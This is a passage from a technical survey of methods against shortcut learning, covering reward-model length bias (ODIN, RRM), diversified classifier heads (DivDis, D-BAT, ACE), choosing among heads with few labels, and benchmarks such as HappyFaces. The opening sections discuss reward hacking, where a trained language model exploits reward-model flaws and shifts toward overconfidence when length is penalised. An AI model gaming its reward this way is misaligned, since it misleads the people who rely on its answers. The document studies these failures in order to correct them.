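Liu, Bo and colleagues infer that the flaws exploit several interacting directions, but a threshold effect may be a simpler explanation. The reward head is linear, so for a pair whose difference lies along the hacking direction, the effects of the two partial removals on the score gap add up to the effect of the full removal. The preference rate changes only when a gap changes sign, so two removals that are each too small to reverse a preference can reverse it together. The averages also hide large differences, since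 removing style alone changed the rate by between −15.4 and +8.6 points. Under either explanation, correcting for style alone leaves most of the problem uncorrected.

Suppressing length can also increase reliance on another feature. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model with a penalty on every token. The strongest penalty shortened the average answer from 204 to 170 tokens, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 while its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Multiple-choice accuracy did not change. The experiment used a simple length penalty, so it doesn't establish that ODIN has the same side effect.

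They also reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases, including ODIN, and concluded that none reports enough evidence to show that it removed a bias without shifting reliance to another feature. They proved that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can show this, because reinforcement learning moves the language model's answers away from that set. Engineers have to examine the trained model's answers and measure their true quality along with other suspect features, such as confidence and flattery. ODIN examined such answers, but mainly for length and quality.

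### ODIN as a special case

*RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) places ODIN within a broader causal model of preferences. A rater's choice can depend on how well each answer serves the prompt, or on artifacts unrelated to the prompt, such as length, bold type or a stock opening phrase. Here again, preference data can't show whether the artifacts matter if they are perfectly correlated with how well the answers serve the prompt. ODIN covers the case of one artifact that engineers can observe. According to Liu, Xiong and colleagues, its separation of quality from length is necessary for length to have no influence on the preference. It may not be sufficient, as the 73% figure illustrates.

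Their own method, RRM, doesn't require anyone to name the artifacts. It adds comparisons that use answers written for other prompts. In these comparisons, an answer written for the prompt always beats one written for a different prompt, and two answers written for other prompts tie. A long, well-formatted answer keeps its length and formatting when moved to the wrong prompt, but it no longer wins, so a reward model that relies only on artifacts will make mistakes.

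They trained the same nine-billion-parameter language model separately with an ordinary reward model, ODIN and RRM. The win rates below are against GPT-4 on a standard set of prompts, and MT-Bench is a test of conversation scored out of 10.

| Reward model | Win rate, adjusted for length | Win rate, unadjusted | MT-Bench | Average characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 33.5% | 41.1% | 7.27 | 2,416 |
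| ODIN | 48.3% | 37.1% | 8.39 | 1,559 |
| RRM | 52.5% | 43.3% | 8.31 | 1,723 |

RRM had higher win rates and ODIN scored slightly higher on MT-Bench, so naming the artifact worked nearly as well as the more general method, at least for length. A reward model could also get all of RRM's added comparisons right while still using length on the original ones, by first checking which answers are on topic and then choosing the longer one when both are.

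### Separate labels for each head

When people can label the shortcut, each head can have its own labels. Daniels and colleagues tried this on the standard bird photographs, where a few labelled birds appear over the wrong background. They trained one head on bird labels and the other on background labels, and kept each method's disagreement loss.

| Method | Average bird accuracy | Worst-group bird accuracy | Average background accuracy |
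|---|---|---|---|
| D-BAT | 89.6% | 50.3% | 91.8% |
| DivDis | 91.7% | 66.9% | 92.4% |
| ACE, bound 0.1 | 87.9% | 54.3% | 89.7% |
| ACE, bound 0.5 | 92.5% | 75.6% | 94.8% |

D-BAT's average bird accuracy was well above the 60.2% it reached with bird labels alone, but its worst-group accuracy was no better than the 51.1% of ordinary training, so its bird head probably still relied on the background. For DivDis and ACE, average bird accuracy was within one point of the result with bird labels for both heads. The background labels mainly taught the second head to recognise backgrounds, which doesn't by itself stop the bird head from using the background too.

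The second set of labels added information only because the dataset has exceptions. If every labelled waterbird appeared over water and every landbird over land, the two sets of labels would be identical. Labelling the backgrounds of the target photographs would then be more useful, since the background head could learn from waterbirds over land. Unlike these labels, length varies by degree. Even if the longer answer always won, the preferred answers would still differ from one another in length, and ODIN's correlation terms could use those differences.

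#### Labelled heads can still share information

Research on concept bottleneck models shows that a head can predict its own label accurately while also carrying other information. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) explains that these models first predict a set of labelled concepts, such as a bird's wing colour and beak shape, and then predict the final class from those concepts alone. This design is meant to make the model's reasoning easy to inspect. Leakage occurs when a concept's score carries information that doesn't belong to the concept. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives the example of a model that encodes the name of a basketball team in its score for "young", which helps it predict "male".

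One cause is that a score holds more information than a yes-or-no label. Suppose a waterbird head gives 0.99 to waterbirds over water and 0.80 to waterbirds over land. It classifies both correctly, but its score also reveals the background. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) explains that the scores preserve some of the input's structure, which a final classifier trained on them can exploit. A final classifier trained on the true concept labels can't learn to do this. Rounding the scores to 0 or 1 weakens the leakage but doesn't eliminate it, according to *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*.

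*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines one form, task leakage, with mutual information. If $C$ is the true concept, $\hat{C}$ is the model's representation of it and $Y$ is the final label, task leakage occurs when

$$I(\hat{C}; Y) > I(C; Y).$$

The model's version of the concept contains more information about the final label than the concept itself does. This can happen even when concept accuracy is high.

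Leakage isn't inevitable. The model introduced in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) showed no sign of it in a test that shuffles the concept labels among the training images and retrains the model. Shuffling makes the concepts meaningless, so a model that relies on their meaning should classify ten kinds of image at the chance rate of 10%, and higher accuracy indicates leakage. But the test would not detect a wing-colour head that relies on the background, because after shuffling the background no longer predicts the wing labels either.

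### Letting a small model absorb the shortcut

Engineers can also give the shortcut to a separate model that can use little else. For questions about pictures, this can be a model that receives only the question. They then train the main model in combination with it, so that the main model learns what the first one can't explain. *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles* (Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer, 2020) replaces the hand-built model with a small general-purpose network. Nobody has to name the shortcut, but the method assumes that the shortcut is simpler than the intended concept.

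The small network outputs a factor $f_l(y \mid x)$ for each class and the large network outputs $f_h(y \mid x)$. The combined prediction is proportional to

$$p(y)\, f_l(y \mid x)\, f_h(y \mid x),$$

where $p(y)$ is the share of class $y$ in the training data. The loss is the cross-entropy of the combined prediction plus 0.2 times that of the small network's own prediction. The second part makes it worthwhile to put simple patterns in the small network. As with ODIN, the engineers discard the part that holds the shortcut and use the large network alone for the final predictions.

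The large network might still learn the shortcut too. To discourage this, each training step fits a simple classifier on top of each network, so that each gives the best prediction it can make alone. Multiplying the two predictions is then correct only if the networks use information that is independent once the label is known. Suppose both use the background, which is right 90% of the time, and the classes are equally common. Each is 90% confident, so the combined confidence is

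$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.9}{0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1} \approx 0.988.$$

The background still predicts the correct label only 90% of the time, so this overconfidence raises the average loss from 0.33 to 0.45. Training can reduce the loss by making one of the networks stop relying on the background.

This pressure disappears when the shortcut matches the label on every training image, because counting a feature twice causes no errors if it is always right. The small network could also fit every label by itself, which would leave the large one little to learn. Clark and colleagues used coloured digits in which the shortcut matched the label on only 90% of the training images.

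They tested the large network on examples where the shortcut misleads or carries no information, and compared it with a main model trained alongside a hand-built shortcut model.

| Test | Ordinary training | Small network | Hand-built shortcut model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits on coloured backgrounds | 67.8% | 81.2% | 84.6% |
| Digits with one coloured patch | 58.5% | 74.3% | 73.0% |
| Questions about pictures | 57.7% | 68.4% | 70.3% |
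| Sentence pairs without giveaway words | 75.6% | 77.6% | 79.8% |
| Animals on misleading backgrounds | 78.4% | 80.0% | 87.7% |

For the questions about pictures, the small network also ruled out very unlikely answers at test time. Without this help, accuracy was 66.1%.

The small network came close to the hand-built model on most tests. The exception was the animal photographs, where knowing the shortcut added almost eight points. On those photographs the combined model reached nearly 100% accuracy on the training data, which appears to have made it harder to fit the simple classifiers stably. Leaving out the independence step raised accuracy slightly, to 81.0%.

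The method also depends on the small network's capacity. When Clark and colleagues used two networks of equal size, the results were often worse than with ordinary training, apparently because the network meant for the shortcut had also learned complex patterns. Training the small network first and then freezing it also failed, sometimes with accuracy close to chance. The frozen network had probably learned much of the intended task, and the main network then avoided what the frozen one had learned.

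## Choosing among the trained heads

Engineers who specify the shortcut before training already know which head to keep. After training with DivDis, D-BAT or ACE, engineers still have to find the head that classifies by animal, which can take as little as one label.

| Method | Cost | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Active querying | a few labels, after training | people can label disputed examples |
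| Random querying | more labels, before or after training | people can label typical target examples, including the disputed ones |
| Heat maps | a look at a few source images | the features occupy different parts of the image |
| Viewing extreme disagreements | a look at a few target images | a person can recognise what separates them |
| Known structure | no labels | the rule holds throughout the target data |

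### What a label is worth

In active querying, as Lee and colleagues define it, engineers rank the target examples by the total distance between the heads' predictions, label the top few, and keep the head that gets the most right. In random querying, they label a random sample instead, which they can do before training ends. These labels also give an unbiased estimate of each head's accuracy.

Choosing photographs to label at random wastes many labels on ones where the heads agree. If one head has learned the animal, the other has learned the background, and the mix rate is 0.1, only about one label in ten is useful. A random sample of 20 photographs has a 12% chance of including none on which the heads disagree, and it takes 29 to bring that chance below 5%.

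If every label is correct and one head is always right, a single disputed photograph is enough. If 10% of labels are wrong, a single one picks the wrong head 10% of the time. A majority of three picks the wrong head only when at least two are wrong, which has probability

$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 0.028,$$

or 2.8%. With five labels it is about 0.9%. These figures assume that labelling errors are independent and no more common on disputed photographs than on others. The second assumption is doubtful, because a cow in an unusual place may also be harder for people to recognise.

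### Label-efficiency experiments

Lee and colleagues tested both kinds of querying on bird photographs and celebrity portraits, with complete correlation in the source data and 4 to 128 target labels. They compared DivDis with two other methods that used the same number of extra labels. The first added labelled exceptions to the source data and trained in the ordinary way. The second, deep feature reweighting, trained an ordinary network, then refitted its last layer on a small labelled set with equal numbers from all four groups. DivDis with 4 labels had higher worst-group accuracy than either alternative with 128.

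The alternatives had the advantage of labelled sets assembled by someone who knew the groups. But DivDis trained on unlabelled target photographs, which the alternatives did not use, so the result shows the value of the whole procedure, including the unlabelled data, rather than of the selection rule alone.

Random querying also did better than the alternatives, but the data made it easy. About half of the target bird photographs are exceptions, so four random labels miss every exception only about 6% of the time. At a mix rate of 0.1, four random labels would miss every exception 66% of the time.

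On the stacked digits and vehicles, one actively chosen label was enough to find the better head, while random querying needed about 32. Perfect heads should need fewer random labels, because the mix rate is 0.5 and every second label should be useful. The vehicle head's mistakes probably explain the difference. Suppose it is right on 75% of images, roughly the accuracy Lee and colleagues report, and the digit head is right on half. If their errors are independent, the vehicle head is right on three quarters of the images where the heads disagree. One random label then finds the better head about 63% of the time, and 32 find it about 98% of the time. Active querying probably avoids this problem because it picks images on which both heads are confident, where the vehicle head is less likely to be wrong.

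Many published results assume a perfect choice of head. Daniels and colleagues, for example, used the test labels to match heads to concepts when they measured the accuracy of ACE, DivDis and D-BAT. Lee and colleagues used 16 actively queried labels to choose the DivDis head for the bird photographs, so their figures reflect any errors in that choice.

### A bound on the number of random labels

Lee and colleagues also prove how many random labels are enough in the worst case. Let $N$ be the number of heads and $\Delta$ the gap in target error between the best head and the second best. To pick the best head with probability at least $1 - \delta$, it is enough to have

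$$m = \frac{2(\ln 2N - \ln \delta)}{\Delta^2}$$

labels. The proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average over a random sample can stray from its true value. A head's measured error differs from its true error by more than $\Delta/2$ with probability at most $2e^{-m\Delta^2/2}$. If no head's measured error is off by that much, the best head also looks best. Adding up the probabilities for all $N$ heads and setting the total equal to $\delta$ gives the formula.

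For two heads and 95% confidence, the bound requires 36 labels when the gap is 0.5 and 877 when it is 0.1. A perfect animal head and a background head have a gap of 0.1 at a mix rate of 0.1, and the direct calculation above gave 29 labels for that pair. The bound is higher because it allows for an unlucky sample for each head separately, even though both heads are tested on the same photographs and a perfect head makes no errors.

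The number of labelled examples needed depends much less on the number of heads than on the gap. Going from 2 heads to 20 raises it by about half, while halving the gap quadruples it. Choosing among many heads can therefore take many labels if some of them are nearly alike, though picking the wrong one of two such heads does little harm. The bound does not apply to active querying, because the examples on which the heads disagree most are not a random sample.

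### Choosing among many heads

When there are many heads, labelling an example that only separates two poor heads doesn't help identify the best one. Research on choosing among existing models addresses this problem. In *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (2026), labelling the examples on which models agree least was the strongest existing method on 17 of 23 datasets. A new method starts the same way, then focuses on distinguishing the leading models. It needed between 14.9% and 81.8% fewer labels than the strongest existing method on each dataset.

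Kay, Van Horn and colleagues (2025), in *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection*, instead keep a running estimate of the probability that each model is the best. They estimate how often each model confuses each pair of classes, request the label that should most reduce uncertainty about which model is best, and update the estimates. On 26 selection tasks, the method needed fewer than 25 labels over half the time to find a model within one percentage point of the best, and fewer than 100 over 80% of the time.

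The starting estimates could be a problem because they use the models' combined vote as provisional labels. If eight of ten heads had learned versions of the background rule, the provisional label for a cow on sand would be "camel", and the animal head would start at a disadvantage. Real labels can correct this, but some of the reduction in labelling would be lost. Selecting a head with no labels at all is riskier. Kay and colleagues cite several studies in which the scores computed by such methods had little or even negative correlation with accuracy on new data.

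### Looking instead of labelling

A person can sometimes choose a head without labelling any target data. Lee and colleagues used Grad-CAM, which produces a heat map of the image regions that most affect a prediction. On a source image of a digit stacked on a vehicle, both heads gave the same label, but one map highlighted the digit and the other the vehicle. Anyone who knows that the task is to classify vehicles can choose the right head from that one image. If a dataset already has outlines of the objects, as ImageNet and COCO do for many photographs, a program could compare the heat maps with the outlines instead.

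Choosing a head by its heat map works best when the concept and the shortcut are in different parts of the image. A heat map would be little help in identifying a head that uses overall brightness, which has no location, or in distinguishing two heads that both use the face in a portrait. The method also requires the map to show accurately what the head uses.

In *Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, a post for the company Aligned AI, Leask, Armstrong and Gorman show a person the target images on which the heads disagree most. To recreate an old story about a tank detector that had learned the weather, they trained a network on photographs of tanks on bright days and empty forests on dark days. The ordinary classifier relied on brightness. Their method produced a second classifier, and the two images with the most extreme disagreements, one in each direction, were enough to tell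 the classifiers apart.

This uses the same images as active querying, but the person tries to work out what each head has learned instead of only supplying a label. That can reveal an unsuspected shortcut, which the engineers can then look for in other data. But two photographs differ in many ways, so the person may settle on the wrong explanation. Looking at a dozen photographs on each side would be an easy safeguard. The post gives no accuracy figures, so it illustrates the method more than it tests it.

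Engineers can choose a head without labels or inspection if they know how the intended concept relates to the shortcut. In some tasks, every example that fits the intended concept must also fit the shortcut, but not the reverse. The right head is then the one that predicts negative wherever the heads differ. Daniels and colleagues use this rule to detect tampered measurements. The rule doesn't work for cows and camels, because cows can appear on sand and camels on grass.

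### What selection cannot do

Choosing among heads does not help if none of them has learned the concept, and a few labels may not reveal this. Suppose the mix rate is 0.2, one head sorts by background and the other by brightness, which happens to fit the source labels but is unrelated to the animal in the target data. When the two heads disagree on a photograph, one of them must be right, and 80% of the time it is the background head. Three labels will therefore usually match the background head more often than the brightness head, and about half the time all three will match it. With 16 labels, the background head would typically be wrong on about three, which would suggest that it hasn't learned the concept either, if the labels are reliable. The extra labels therefore help check the whole set of heads. Active labels can't reveal errors that all the heads share, so the check should include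 some randomly chosen ones.

Selection also fails if people can't judge the disputed cases. Labels that are right only half the time carry no information, however many there are. If labels are wrong more often than right, adding more makes the wrong choice more likely. For example, if the same shortcut misleads people and they mislabel 60% of disputed examples, selecting by one label gives the wrong head 60% of the time, by a majority of three 65%, and by a majority of five 68%.

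Describing the intended concept in words isn't yet a reliable substitute. Anthropic compared several methods on binary text-classification tasks where the prompt specified which feature to use. Most methods found the most salient feature instead, and combining models helped only occasionally.

### Keeping all the heads

Engineers can keep all the heads and weight their predictions by how well each does on a few target labels, as Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024) do in *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*. If head $k$ makes $L_k$ mistakes on those labels, its weight is proportional to $e^{-L_k}$. With two heads, the better one gets a weight of 0.73 if it makes one fewer mistake than the other, and 0.95 if it makes three fewer. A wrong label can therefore reduce the right head's weight without eliminating that head.

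Counting mistakes is important when weighting the heads, because with cross-entropy a single mislabelled example can cut a head's weight a thousandfold. This happens when the head gives the incorrect label a probability of 0.001. In one test on reward models, ten labels raised accuracy from 58.6% to 71.3% when the weights depended on mistakes, but only to 62.3% when they depended on cross-entropy.

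The method used 100 heads on a shared body and made the heads differ by adding fixed random networks to their outputs, rather than by using a disagreement loss. On a standard benchmark for reward models, the original two-billion-parameter model scored 88.4%. The reweighted heads scored 86.5% with one label for each type of data, 88.5% with five and 89.7% with ten. A weighting chosen using the test answers scored 93.1%, so there were better heads or weights than those chosen with a few labels. Reweighting did no better than equal weights on four datasets with other kinds of shift, such as wildlife photographs from new cameras. Lee, Williams and colleagues suggest that no combination of the heads matched the right behaviour on those datasets.

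#### Disagreement as a warning

A system can also keep all the heads and send an example to a person whenever they disagree. This avoids having to choose a head and catches mistakes that only one head makes. But at a mix rate of 0.25, someone has to review a quarter of all photographs for as long as the system runs, whereas choosing a head takes a few labels once. It also misses cases where all the heads make the same mistake.

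A simpler warning is already available from the average of the heads' predictions. Its entropy measures how uncertain the average is, and splits exactly into two parts:

$$H(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m) + D.$$

Here $p_m$ is the prediction of head $m$, $\bar p$ is the average over $M$ heads, and $D$ is their disagreement, measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence. Suppose two heads each give a blurred photograph a 50% chance of showing a cow. For a clear photograph of a cow on sand, one gives 99% and the other 1%. The average is 50% for both photographs, so its entropy is 0.69 each time, but the disagreement is zero for the blurred photograph and 0.64 for the cow on sand. Selecting cases by entropy would send both photographs to a reviewer, while disagreement helps explain why each is uncertain.

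Bernardino and Aparicio (2026), in *Disagreeing for All the Wrong Reasons*, examined when disagreement helps to find a classifier's errors. In their model, each member's raw score is the sum of the true signal, an ambiguity that all members share, and the member's own noise. If the noise is equally large in every case, disagreement adds nothing once the average score is known. If some cases are noisier, disagreement identifies them, but the most that this can change the estimated probability of error is

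$$\frac{0.23\,(\tau_1^2 - \tau_0^2)}{M s^2},$$

where $\tau_1^2$ and $\tau_0^2$ are the noise variances in noisy and ordinary cases and $s^2$ is the variance of the shared ambiguity. With $s = 0.5$, $\tau_0 = 0.3$ and $\tau_1 = 0.9$, the limit is 22 percentage points for three members and 2 for thirty. More members make the noisy cases easier to recognise, but averaging also cancels more of the noise, so knowing which cases are noisy matters less.

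They then simulated a reviewer who can check 10% of cases. In all 40 settings, ranking cases by disagreement alone caught fewer errors than ranking by entropy, by 13 to 65 percentage points. The best score that combined the average with the members' spread gained at most 3.7 points over entropy.

These members are noisy copies of one signal. That description fits an ordinary ensemble better than heads trained to use different features. Țifrea, Stavarache and Yang (2020), in *Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement*, compared both kinds for detecting images from classes absent from the labelled data. To make five networks disagree, they trained each on the labelled data plus a batch of unlabelled images. They assigned the whole batch to one class, using a different class for each network. They stopped training early, because networks tend to learn wrong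 labels late. The networks still classified images from familiar classes correctly but gave conflicting answers on images from new classes.

| Ensemble | Entropy of the average | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Trained to disagree | 0.77 | 0.94 |

The figures are average areas under the detection curve over six pairs of datasets. Disagreement was the better signal only for the networks trained to disagree. The result doesn't contradict the simulations, because the task was to detect unfamiliar images rather than errors, but it does limit how far the simulations apply to heads trained to differ.

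Too much disagreement makes the warning less useful. Țifrea and colleagues found that without early stopping, the networks also disagree on familiar images and raise false alarms. DivDis can have the same problem when the mix rate is low, because independent heads then have to disagree about some ordinary images of cows on grass and camels on sand.

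## Evidence that a head has learned the broad concept

Choosing the better of two heads shows only that it beats the other one. An engineer who wants an animal classifier also needs to know whether the head has learned the broad concept, meaning that it can recognise a cow in a snowfield or a zoo even if neither the labelled nor the unlabelled photographs included such places. Many published scores don't distinguish this from the narrower ability to tell cows from camels in the target photographs.

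### Disagreement alone

DivDis, D-BAT and ACE train heads to fit the source labels and differ on the target data. Finding that the heads do this shows that the optimiser worked and that the heads are not copies of one another. It is weak evidence that any head has learned the broad concept, because they could all be wrong.

Benoit and colleagues prove that a set of $n$ target examples can have $2n - 1$ heads that all disagree with one another on at least half of the examples, even though none does better than chance. Suppose the target examples are four photographs, two of cows followed by two of camels. One head calls all four cows, another calls all four camels, and a third answers cow, camel, cow, camel. With four more heads, this makes seven answer patterns, no two of which match on more than two photographs and none of which is right about more than two. A network flexible enough to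 give any answers on the target data could represent all of these heads while fitting the source labels perfectly.

Trained heads can disagree without learning either concept well. When Daniels and colleagues ran D-BAT on the standard bird photographs, its best head for birds was right 60.2% of the time, and its best head for backgrounds was right 68.7% of the time, where chance is 50%. About 79% of the birds in the target data belong to one class, so always predicting that class would have been more accurate than D-BAT's bird head.

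### Heat maps and probes

Heat maps give slightly better evidence, because they suggest what each head uses. Lee and colleagues made Grad-CAM maps for seven randomly chosen source images of stacked digits and vehicles, and the maps distinguished the digit head from the vehicle head in all seven. If the maps are accurate, the two heads don't both rely on the digit.

The maps do not show how well a head has learned the objects they highlight. A map that highlights a truck looks much the same whether the head has learned what trucks look like or just one edge that happens to separate the training trucks from the training cars. The vehicle head was right on only a little over 75% of the target images, whereas one of the networks that Shah and colleagues trained on the cars and trucks alone reached 95.4%.

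Two heads can also have different heat maps while using the same feature, because many heat maps are based on gradients, and perpendicular gradients can encode identical information. Pagliardini and colleagues applied Teney and colleagues' penalty, which forces gradients apart, to two heads trained on images with a 0 or 1 stacked above a 7 or 9. They measured accuracy on images in which the top digit was random, so only a head that had learned the bottom digit could do well. Some settings lowered accuracy on ordinary images, and still neither head captured either digit particularly well. Settings that kept ordinary accuracy close to 100% improved accuracy on the randomised images only marginally. Gradient-based maps of these heads could look different even though both heads relied on the top digit.

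A probe is a small classifier trained on a network's internal features to predict a labelled concept, such as the background. If the probe predicts the background accurately, the features contain information about it, but a particular head may not use that information. In DivDis and ACE, the heads share a body, so they receive the same features. A probe on the body therefore gives one result for all the heads and can't distinguish the animal head from the background head.

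In the tumour experiment of Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, the network's features held useful information that an ordinary classifier on top of them did not use. A probe's failure can be more informative than its success, because if a well-trained linear probe can't identify the animal from the shared features, no single-layer head on that body can classify by animal either.

Changing the image and watching the prediction is more reliable than either method, because it measures which features a head uses. If replacing the digit but not the vehicle changes a head's answers, the head relies on the digit. Both Shah and colleagues and Yunis used this test to identify the feature behind each network's predictions. The test requires editing or recombining images, which is easy with stacked images and hard with most photographs.

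### Accuracy in each group

When editing isn't possible, engineers can collect test photographs covering every combination of concept and shortcut, then measure accuracy on each combination. A head that classifies entirely by background gets every cow on sand wrong, so high worst-group accuracy, meaning accuracy on the lowest-scoring combination, rules out such a head.

Lee and colleagues made completely correlated versions of three datasets by deleting every source example that broke the shortcut. For the bird dataset, they deleted 240 of 4,795 photographs. For the portraits, they used four pairs of attributes. The table below lists the intended concept first in each pair.

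| Task | Ordinary training: average | Ordinary training: worst group | DivDis: average | DivDis: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird type, background | 60.5% | 7.0% | 87.6% | 82.4% |
| Open mouth, lipstick | 70.9% | 57.0% | 90.8% | 85.6% |
| Attractive, smiling | 73.1% | 41.1% | 79.5% | 68.5% |
| Wavy hair, high cheekbones | 87.0% | 71.9% | 80.6% | 67.1% |
| Heavy makeup, big lips | 63.9% | 23.0% | 84.8% | 73.5% |
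| Sentence contradiction, negation words | 53.2% | 22.8% | 79.9% | 71.5% |

DivDis did better than ordinary training on five of the six tasks, with worst-group accuracy 27 to 75 percentage points higher. On wavy hair it did worse than ordinary training, which was already fairly accurate. Perhaps hair was the easier feature to learn, in which case pushing the heads apart would have helped little.

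The results on the sentence pairs show that average accuracy can hide poor performance on one group. JTT, an existing method, trains a network twice and gives more weight the second time to examples that the first network got wrong. Its average accuracy on the sentence pairs was 80.0%, practically the same as that of DivDis, but its worst-group accuracy was only 40.5%. This would be expected, because the training data had no exceptions for JTT to give more weight to.

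The size of DivDis's lead on the birds depends on the baseline. Lee and colleagues report 7.0% for the single network, 34.8% for an ordinary ensemble of two, and 33.4% for two models trained with their own version of Teney and colleagues' gradient penalty. They do not explain why two ordinary networks did so much better than one. The gradient-penalty figure is a weak test of that method, which needed dozens of models to reach the harder features in its original experiments. It is also risky to compare a method with someone else's version of a rival, because that version's results can differ widely from the published ones. On the collages of four small pictures, Lee and colleagues' version of the gradient penalty scored 70.0% on house numbers with eight models, compared with the 82.1% that Teney and colleagues had published. With 16 models it scored 86.3%, compared with a published 72.1%.

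Group accuracy is misleading when the groups leave out a relevant feature. The four bird groups cover bird type and background, the features that the dataset's designers varied by pasting each bird onto a separate photograph of a place. A high score shows that the head can ignore these backgrounds, but not how it would handle a real photograph in which the bird is partly hidden or badly lit.

#### A medical example

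Lee and colleagues also tested DivDis on the chest X-rays, in which a drain is often a sign of a collapsed lung. They measured the area under the curve separately for patients with and without a drain. The area under the curve is the probability that the classifier scores a patient with a collapsed lung higher than one without.

| | Ordinary training | DivDis |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a drain | 0.904 | 0.902 |
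| Patients without a drain | 0.717 | 0.737 |
| All patients | 0.828 | 0.836 |
| Overall accuracy | 88.3% | 93.4% |

Lee and colleagues conclude that the chosen head relies more on the lung. The gap between the two groups of patients did shrink, which supports their conclusion, but only from 0.187 to 0.165. About 88% of the gap remained, so the head may still depend heavily on the drain. Accuracy rose by five points, but the area under the curve hardly moved. The head ranks patients almost as before, so most of the accuracy gain probably comes from a better cut-off between positive and negative.

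Half of the unlabelled X-rays showed a drain. Someone had to know which images these were to create that balance, so a hospital that had never suspected that drains mattered could not have assembled the same data.

### Whether every head matches a concept

Researchers usually measure worst-group accuracy only for the head they intend to use. Measuring the other heads as well shows whether training separated the concepts or merely produced one good classifier. Daniels and colleagues measured every head on the standard bird photographs, after training them all on bird labels alone. In half of the test photographs, the background conflicts with the bird. If a head makes no mistakes on the other half and its predictions match the background in a share $b$ of all test photographs, they must match the background in a share $2b - 1$ of the conflicting ones. The last column gives this share.

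| Method | Bird accuracy | Background accuracy | Follows the background when the two conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE, bound 0.5 | 92.8% | 90.7% | 81% |
| DivDis | 91.0% | 72.9% | 46% |
| ACE, bound 0.1 | 88.9% | 74.0% | 48% |
| Ordinary training | 84.7% | 63.1% | 26% |

DivDis and ACE with a bound of 0.5 produced almost equally good bird heads but very different second heads. DivDis's second head had learned a blend of bird and background, since it followed the bird slightly more often than the background when the two conflicted. The network could have learned the background, since Daniels and colleagues got 92.4% from the same head when they gave it background labels.

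The weak second head matters for judging the method, though someone who only wants to classify birds may not care, because they will use the bird head. If a geographer had labelled the same photographs by background, they would have needed a background head, which DivDis failed to produce. They would have had to choose between a bird classifier and a head that blends bird and background.

Benchmarks that score only the intended concept can't detect whether a method is biased towards that concept for reasons unrelated to the labels. Daniels and colleagues found that DivDis was more accurate on the intended concept than on the shortcut in bird and portrait tasks where the two were completely correlated. Ordinary training favours the shortcut on these tasks. The labels fit both equally well, so they can't have caused DivDis's bias, which may come from the network's starting features or from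 the loss. DivDis would look worse on a task where the bias went the other way. Swapping the roles of the concept and the shortcut, then training again, is a simple way to check whether a good score depends on such a bias.

The collages test four concepts at once. With four heads, DivDis's best head for each concept reached 99.4% on digits, 75.1% on house numbers, 66.1% on clothing and 53.4% on vehicles. A network trained on collages where only the vehicles predict the label can reach 68.7%, so the best head on vehicles recovered 3.4 of the 18.7 points available above chance. The average over the four concepts is 73.5%, which hides that no head had really learned the vehicles.

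#### HappyFaces

*Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* introduces HappyFaces, an image benchmark released by Aligned AI. Each image shows a smiling or unsmiling face with the word "HAPPY" or "SAD" written across it. The word and the expression always match in the labelled images, but they conflict in some of the unlabelled ones. The algorithm has to return one classifier for the word and one for the expression, without being told what the features are. The score is the classifiers' accuracy averaged over the four combinations of word and expression.

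Two classifiers can score 0.75 without separating the word from the expression. Two copies of a perfect word classifier are right about the word on every image and about the expression on half of them, which averages to 0.75. Two classifiers that fit the labels but guess whenever the word and the expression conflict also score 0.75. The useful range is therefore 0.75 to 1. If the classifiers make no mistakes on images where the word and the expression agree, a score of 0.9 means that they are right on 80% of the images where the two conflict.

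Methods score higher on the HappyFaces benchmark if they succeed with fewer conflicting images in the unlabelled data, which makes it closer to a realistic new setting than a test at a mix rate of 0.5. Its weakness is that the two features are easy to tell apart. A program that cropped each image into a face and a word could do well, but only because its author already knew what the features were. An algorithm could also do well without any disagreement loss, by sorting the unlabelled images into four clusters and pairing the clusters in two ways. Ordinary photographs rarely fall into four clean groups, so a high score on HappyFaces is weak evidence that a method will work on them.

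### Transfer to a third setting

A head can pass all the tests so far without learning the broad concept, because those tests can use images from the same setting as the unlabelled training data. Suppose that all the cows in the labelled photographs wear yellow ear tags, and so do the cows in the unlabelled photographs, which come from one desert. A head that detects ear tags fits every label and disagrees with the background head wherever a cow detector would. It also passes a group-by-group test on new photographs from that desert, but fails in another desert where the cows have no tags.

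The most direct evidence that a head generalises is its performance on a third dataset, one that was not used to provide labels or to train the heads to disagree. Training had no opportunity to fit the head to this data, even without labels. A head that learned a narrower feature could still pass the test if that feature happens to match the broad concept in the third dataset too.

Pagliardini and colleagues ran experiments of this kind with D-BAT, taking the unlabelled images from the test distribution in one version and from a different distribution in the other. In the second version, the unlabelled stacked images combined the digits with pictures from every category except the two in the test. The vehicle task, for example, used frogs and cats but no cars or trucks. The unlabelled tumour images came from a different hospital.

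| Test images | Ordinary training | D-BAT, unlabelled images like the test images | D-BAT, other unlabelled images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit with coat or dress | 52.9% | 94.8% | 89.0% |
| Digit with car or truck | 50.0% | 73.3% | 58.0% |
| Tumours, new hospital | 80.3% | 93.1% | 88.8% |

On clothing, D-BAT kept 39.0 of its 44.8 points above chance. This is good evidence that the second model learned something general about coats and dresses, since it had never seen either with the wrong digit. On vehicles, D-BAT kept only 8.0 of its 23.3 points above chance, which suggests that the second model learned only a little about cars and trucks.

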